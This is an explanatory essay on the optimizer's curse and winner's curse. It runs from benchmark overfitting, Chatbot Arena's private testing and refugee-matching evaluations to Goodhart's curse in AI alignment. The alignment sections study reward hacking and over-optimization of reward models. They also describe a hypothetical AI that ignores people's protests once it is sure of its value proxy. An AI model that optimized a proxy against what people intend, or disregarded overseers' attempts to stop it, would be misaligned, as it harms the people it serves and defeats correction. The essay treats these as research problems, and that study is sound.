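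Developers usually guard against this bias with sample splitting. They compare models on a *validation set*, pick one, and then measure it on a *test set* that they didn't use to make the choice. But each set is smaller, so the scores are noisier. If the developers split the 1,000 questions in half, the standard deviation of each score rises to 1.8 points, which makes it harder to find the best model when the models really do differ.

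Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010) that tuning a model's settings to a noisy validation score can produce worse settings. The resulting loss in performance is often as large as the differences between the learning algorithms that researchers want to compare. Reporting the score that guided the tuning adds a second error, in predicting how well the model will perform on new data. They recommended treating tuning as part of training and repeating it from scratch for every split of the data, so that the final evaluation always uses data that wasn't used for tuning.

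Public benchmarks seem to be an exception to this rule. Thousands of researchers have measured their models on the same test sets for years and kept what scored well, which gradually turns a test set into a validation set. Two studies from 2019 looked for the resulting overfitting and found little. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two popular image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, the larger of the two, but the models that had done best on the old test generally still did best. Each gain on the old test corresponded to a somewhat larger gain on the new one. If the later models had just been lucky on the old test, their advantage should have shrunk. The researchers concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

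*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al.) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants can repeatedly check their scores on one part of the test data, while a hidden part determines the final ranking. Scores on the two parts mostly agreed closely.

These results fit the theory, for several reasons:

- **Large tests leave little noise to select.** ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 images, so an 80% accurate model's score has a standard deviation of only 0.18 points. Even the best of 1,000 equally good models would average only about 0.6 points too high.
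- **The models truly differed.** Image recognition improved by tens of points over the decade, far more than the noise.
- **Models make similar mistakes.** In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania and colleagues found that ImageNet models agree with each other much more than their accuracy alone would explain. Such correlation weakens the curse. In the example of 20 models, a correlation of one half between the errors would lower the winner's average score from 82.4% to 81.7%.

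The evidence is therefore reassuring about large tests and substantial improvements. It says much less about close contests decided by small samples.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, and an AI model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time against it.

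In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only one. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. According to the paper's conference version, the provider with 27 variants then published a model that took second place.

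In simulations by Singh and colleagues, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above a single submission. A summary in the same paper still gives an older figure of about 100 points for ten variants. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the 100-point figure came from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it would fade as new votes came in.

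The two estimates measure different things. In the researchers' simulation, the variants differ in true quality, so some of the 50 points come from finding a better model. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that defends the leaderboard, makes this distinction and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Only the part of the gain due to noise is the optimizer's curse, and 11 points is a plausible size for it. The highest score among 50 equally good models is on average 2.25 standard deviations too high, so 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5 points for each score.

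Scores are noisier when they are based on fewer votes. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice, and the two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. They did, but a provider with several entries can exploit this noise. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, publishing the higher of two identical entries inflates the score by about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that may reflect both noise and real differences.

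LMArena also said that it published only the score of the model a company released. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that this reply didn't address the cherry-picking problem. A company can test several models and release the one that scored best, and the public never sees the other scores.

Both sides had something at stake. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena's paid evaluation service had since reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*.

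Training on the test questions, or on close copies of them, is a separate problem. Companies with models on the leaderboard receive many of the visitors' prompts, and 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They tested each version on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, where they compared its answers with those of the same competing model.

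| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena pointed out that an AI model judged these answers, so the results do not show how much human votes would change. Still, this differs from selection on noise because the model does become better at the kind of question on the test, though not at other tasks. New votes on similar prompts would confirm its higher score, whereas a score that was high by luck would fall.

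Arena has adopted some of the suggested reforms. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes the released model until it has been evaluated again. But companies can still test multiple variants and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and allow perhaps three variants at a time.

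Calculating the score from new votes alone is a form of sample splitting and removes the bias completely. Combining new votes with the old ones only reduces it. For example, if a score has an 11-point bias from 3,000 private votes, adding 2,000 new ones lowers the bias to about 7 points.

### Refugee matching, where sample splitting fails

A test set can show how well a model predicts what happened, but not directly what would have happened under a different decision. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies this problem in refugee resettlement. Earlier researchers had trained models to predict whether a refugee would find work in each of many American locations, then assigned refugees to the places with the best predictions. They used their models to evaluate the new assignments and estimated that employment would rise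 by 22% to 75%.

Bastani and colleagues built a simulation based on one of these studies, with 43 locations, 33,000 past refugees for training and 1,000 new ones to place. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal factor and a location factor, so a location's effect was the same for everyone. Every location was full, so moving one refugee to a better place meant moving another to a worse one, and no assignment could raise expected employment.

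The model-based evaluation still showed gains of around 60% with the original study's type of model. The program had 43 predictions for each refugee and favored the highest ones, so it counted prediction errors as benefits. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains, though Bastani and colleagues warn that the ranking of the three types can change under different settings.

A second model trained on separate data does not reliably solve the problem. The proof for sample splitting requires the second estimate to be unbiased, and two models can share a bias even when they share no data. Suppose that good English helps refugees equally in towns A and B, but nearly all past refugees went to B, so the data barely show whether English helps everywhere or only in B. Many methods penalize large effects to avoid fitting noise, and such a method may attribute half of the benefit to English in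 general and half to English in B. The model will then wrongly recommend B for good English speakers and A for the rest. A second model trained on new data will split the benefit the same way and produce the same false gain. If each standard deviation of English skill raises the outcome by b, the false gain is about 0.2b per person.

This model can still predict accurately for past refugees, because nearly all of them went to B. Standard accuracy checks therefore miss the problem. Bastani and colleagues found 55 articles from the past decade in the journal Management Science that used data to choose a policy and then estimated its benefit. All but two used a model to estimate the benefit, and 35 used the same model for both steps.

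An unbiased alternative uses only real outcomes. If past placements were random with known probabilities, an evaluator can look at the refugees who went where the new policy would have sent them, and give more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. With 43 locations, few refugees match in this way, and in the simulation the results were too noisy to be useful. The simulation shows that a model-based evaluation would show large gains even if the real matching programs were ineffective, but not that they are ineffective. After seeing the criticism, one of the original research teams began to estimate its program's gains without relying on the model, and Bastani and colleagues describe the preliminary results as promising.

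## Regressional Goodhart and Goodhart's curse in AI alignment

The estimates in the previous sections were imperfect measures of what the decision maker cared about. Often people can measure only a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for the goal. Schools want pupils to learn, but they measure test scores. The same problem arises in AI *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because developers have to turn those goals into something a computer can score.

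The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in 2017 that the law covers at least four mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define them more formally. A basketball team that picks its players by height could run into all four:

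- **Regressional:** Selecting for a high proxy also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal. The tallest candidates will usually be less exceptional as players than they are in height.
- **Extremal:** At extreme values of the proxy, its usual relationship with the goal may break down. The tallest man on record, at 2.72 meters, needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal:** Raising the proxy directly may do nothing for the goal. High heels make players taller but no better.
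- **Adversarial:** People with other goals manipulate the proxy once they know that someone is selecting on it. Players exaggerate their height.

In the simplest regressional model, the proxy is U = V + X, where V is the true value (not the estimate, as in earlier sections) and X is an independent error. An option with a high U probably has a high V, but it probably has a high X too, so V tends to fall short of U. Garrabrant considers regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four mechanisms, because the option with the highest proxy is still the best one to pick. He also considers it the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and the goal differ at all.

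*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) equates regressional Goodhart with the optimizer's curse and recommends the Bayesian correction, which sometimes improves the choice as well as the forecast. In its example, the goal has a standard deviation of 1 and the error is either +10 or −10, with equal probability. If the proxy is 10.5, the goal is almost certainly 0.5, and if the proxy is −8.5, the goal is almost certainly 1.5, so the option with the much lower proxy is almost certainly better. With 100 options, the correction raises the average goal value of the chosen option from about 2.2 to 2.5.

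Demski and Garrabrant see two problems with this solution. The calculation is often too large for any computer, and its result is trustworthy only if the prior allows for the way the world is. The second problem is more serious for extremal Goodhart, where someone has to trust a prior to judge proposals that a search has optimized to score well under it.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term *Goodhart's curse* for what he expects when a powerful AI optimizes a proxy for human values. His argument runs as follows:

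1. Nobody can write down human values, V, exactly, so the AI acts on an approximation, U.
2. The AI looks for the option with the highest U.
3. Because of the optimizer's curse, U is likely to be too high for that option, even if it is an unbiased estimate of V.
4. The largest overestimates tend to occur where U is least accurate, so the search favors those options.
5. A more powerful AI searches more options and finds larger errors, including ones its designers never noticed.

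Yudkowsky concludes that strong optimization will turn small mistakes in U into serious failures. This doesn't require the AI to be hostile, because searching for very high values of U is enough to lead it to the mistakes.

Yudkowsky illustrates the role of accuracy with ten imagined actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. If the errors are normal and independent, a bad action has the highest estimate about nine times in ten. On average, the action with the highest estimate is estimated at about $99 but is worth about −$17. Picking an action at random would lose only $5 on average.

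Shrinkage would solve this problem if the AI had the right prior and error sizes. With a prior that matches the ten true values (a mean of −$5 and an SD of $15) and the correct error sizes, the estimates for the bad actions shrink almost all the way to the mean, and the AI practically always picks a good action. But Yudkowsky points out that the prior and the error sizes are estimates too, and a wide search will find the options for which they are wrong. If the AI used an error SD of $10 for the bad actions instead of $100, it would still pick one of them 88% of the time.

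Another proposal is to make the AI uncertain about human values, so that it avoids options it can't judge. Yudkowsky replies that the designers still have to define the target the AI is uncertain about. As the AI learns more, its estimate moves closer to that target, but learning doesn't correct the differences between the target and true human values.

Suppose the designers define human values by some property of human brains. As long as the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's protests as evidence and holds back. Later it scans a brain in full detail and concludes that giving everyone heroin best satisfies the definition. It is now certain what the definition favors, so it learns nothing from people shouting "stop". An AI cautious enough to rule out every such case might never act, and its programmers would then be tempted to relax that caution wherever it seemed safe.

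### Whether the choice suffers or only the forecast

Critics object that the optimizer's curse biases an AI's forecast but doesn't make its choice worse. If an AI expects an excellent future and the result is only very good, the overestimate has left nobody worse off. An AI that could tell which of two plans is better, but never estimated how good either one is, would have no forecast for the result to fall short of. Yet it could choose exactly the same plans as an AI that makes forecasts.

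This objection is right if U and V follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation ρ. In that case:

E[V | U] = E[V] + ρ(σ_V/σ_U)(U − E[U])

where σ_V and σ_U are the standard deviations of V and U. The expected goal rises in a straight line with the proxy, so the highest proxy is always the best pick. If V and X are independent and each has an SD of 1, the best of 1,000 options has an average U of 4.6, made up of 2.3 from the goal and 2.3 from error. The best of a million has 3.4 of each. The wider search increases the overestimate by half, but it increases the goal by half as well. Yudkowsky acknowledges the normal case and says that nobody has yet worked out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse.

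The ten actions don't fit this pattern because the worse ones have larger errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a similar example with unlimited options. The goal, V, is normal with an SD of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. U is unbiased for every option, but a very high U almost always comes from a mediocre option with a huge error, so the expected V of the selected option stays limited however wide the search. The paper puts this limit at 0, but it is 1, because the mediocre options with V closest to 1 need the smallest error to reach a given high U.

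If the error is independent of V, selection cannot do worse than picking at random, because a better option always has a better chance of reaching a high U. Overestimation alone would only make the forecast wrong. Yudkowsky's argument that selection leads to harmful choices therefore depends on U being less accurate, or biased further upward, for some options than for others.

### Heavy-tailed errors

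Even with independent errors, strong selection can become useless. Kwa and colleagues prove this for heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous. Their theorem has three conditions:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*. Roughly, when the sum of two such errors is enormous, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it.
- V has a much lighter tail than X. For some p > 1, the ratio t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

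Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V] as the threshold t rises. Options with extreme proxy scores are then no better on average than options picked at random.

This happens because an extreme score is most likely to come from one huge error. Suppose the goal V is normal with an SD of 1, and the probability density of a large error X falls as 1/X⁴. A proxy score of 10 could come from V = 5 and X = 5, or from V = 0 and X = 10. The second combination is about 17,000 times as likely. If X were also normal with an SD of 1, the first would be 72 billion times as likely as the second. With the heavy-tailed error, the expected value of V at a high score U is about 4/U, which is 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.04 at a score of 100. The best pick therefore has a moderately high score.

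A companion theorem covers independent errors with very light tails, such as normally distributed errors. If V has a finite mean and no upper limit, its conditional expected value grows without bound as the threshold rises.

AI developers often try to prevent over-optimization by penalizing a model for changing too much in training. The usual measure of change is *KL divergence*, which compares how likely the old and new versions are to give each answer. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. The new version can give answers that score above t a fraction c/t of the time and otherwise behave like the old one. This raises its average score by at least about c, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows. For example, if the old version scores above t with probability 1/t³ and c is 10, the divergence is 0.15 for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 for t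 = 1 million. If the true goal is light-tailed, such a small change can barely improve it, so nearly all of the increase in score is error. The penalty doesn't rule out this strategy, though training won't necessarily find it.

### Over-optimized reward models

Many developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

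In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized too far against a proxy for human judgment. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

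As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

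These GPT-3-era models are small by today's standards, but simple regressional error cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the expected gold score might rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would still rise steadily. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall, and most of the β term, to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after the answers have become far too long.

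Heavy-tailed error could also produce a fall, so Kwa and colleagues looked for it in two open reward models. One model's scores for 30,000 random texts looked roughly normal, as did the other's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The second model's scores for random texts were ambiguous. They also searched for texts that this model would score unusually highly. The best one was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence, yet it would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

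Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, so Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause of the fall is that the errors depend on quality. They could not rule out heavy tails in the reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

### Picking the best of n answers

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) connect best-of-n sampling to the winner's curse in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They prove that, under certain conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. This doesn't establish their claim that a rise and fall is inevitable, because quality could also rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall before it rises.

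In one test, the proxy was perfect except for the top 5% of 60,000 answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. From about n = 50, a rule that sometimes chose lower-scoring answers achieved 10% more true reward than always choosing the highest-scoring one.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used questions with known answers so they could measure correctness directly. A language model with 3 billion parameters generated up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model selected one. The researchers also trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. A large prediction error indicated an unusual answer, whose score was less trustworthy, so they subtracted a penalty from that score. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

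| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Choosing from more answers made both the forecast and the choices worse. The penalty helped on all three tests, although the researchers had trained the network only on GSM8K questions. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best, which suggests this reward model was a poor guide there.

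How well best-of-n performs also depends on the measure of success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) evaluates it by win rate in pairwise comparisons instead of average true reward. The paper finds that best-of-n can still select responses that score well because of errors in the reward model, and proposes a variant that provably avoids this.

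Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support. They repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers per question. In their theory, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

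where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, further search has no more information to use. Because K is close to log n − 1 for best-of-n, the useful number of answers grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The gain grows slowly. By this formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the peak by about 41%. In the experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the √(log M) curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fit about equally well, but curves proportional to M or √M fit much worse.

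*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot know in advance where optimization will start to do harm, and so need a principled limit on how strongly they optimize general-purpose AI. Khalaf and colleagues do have a method for finding the best n, but it requires true scores for a sample of answers. True scores are easy to get for school mathematics but much harder for plans that no person can evaluate.

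Demski and Garrabrant discuss *quantilization*, a proposal that limits the damage from overestimation without requiring the true score of each option. The AI starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the top fraction f by proxy score. If the average overestimate across the whole distribution is at most c, the average among the selected actions is at most c/f, even if all the overestimation is in that fraction. Similarly, best-of-n sampling makes each answer at most n times as likely as before, so its average overestimate is at most nc. Both limits depend on a trusted distribution and a reliable value for c, and Demski and Garrabrant don't know where to get either.
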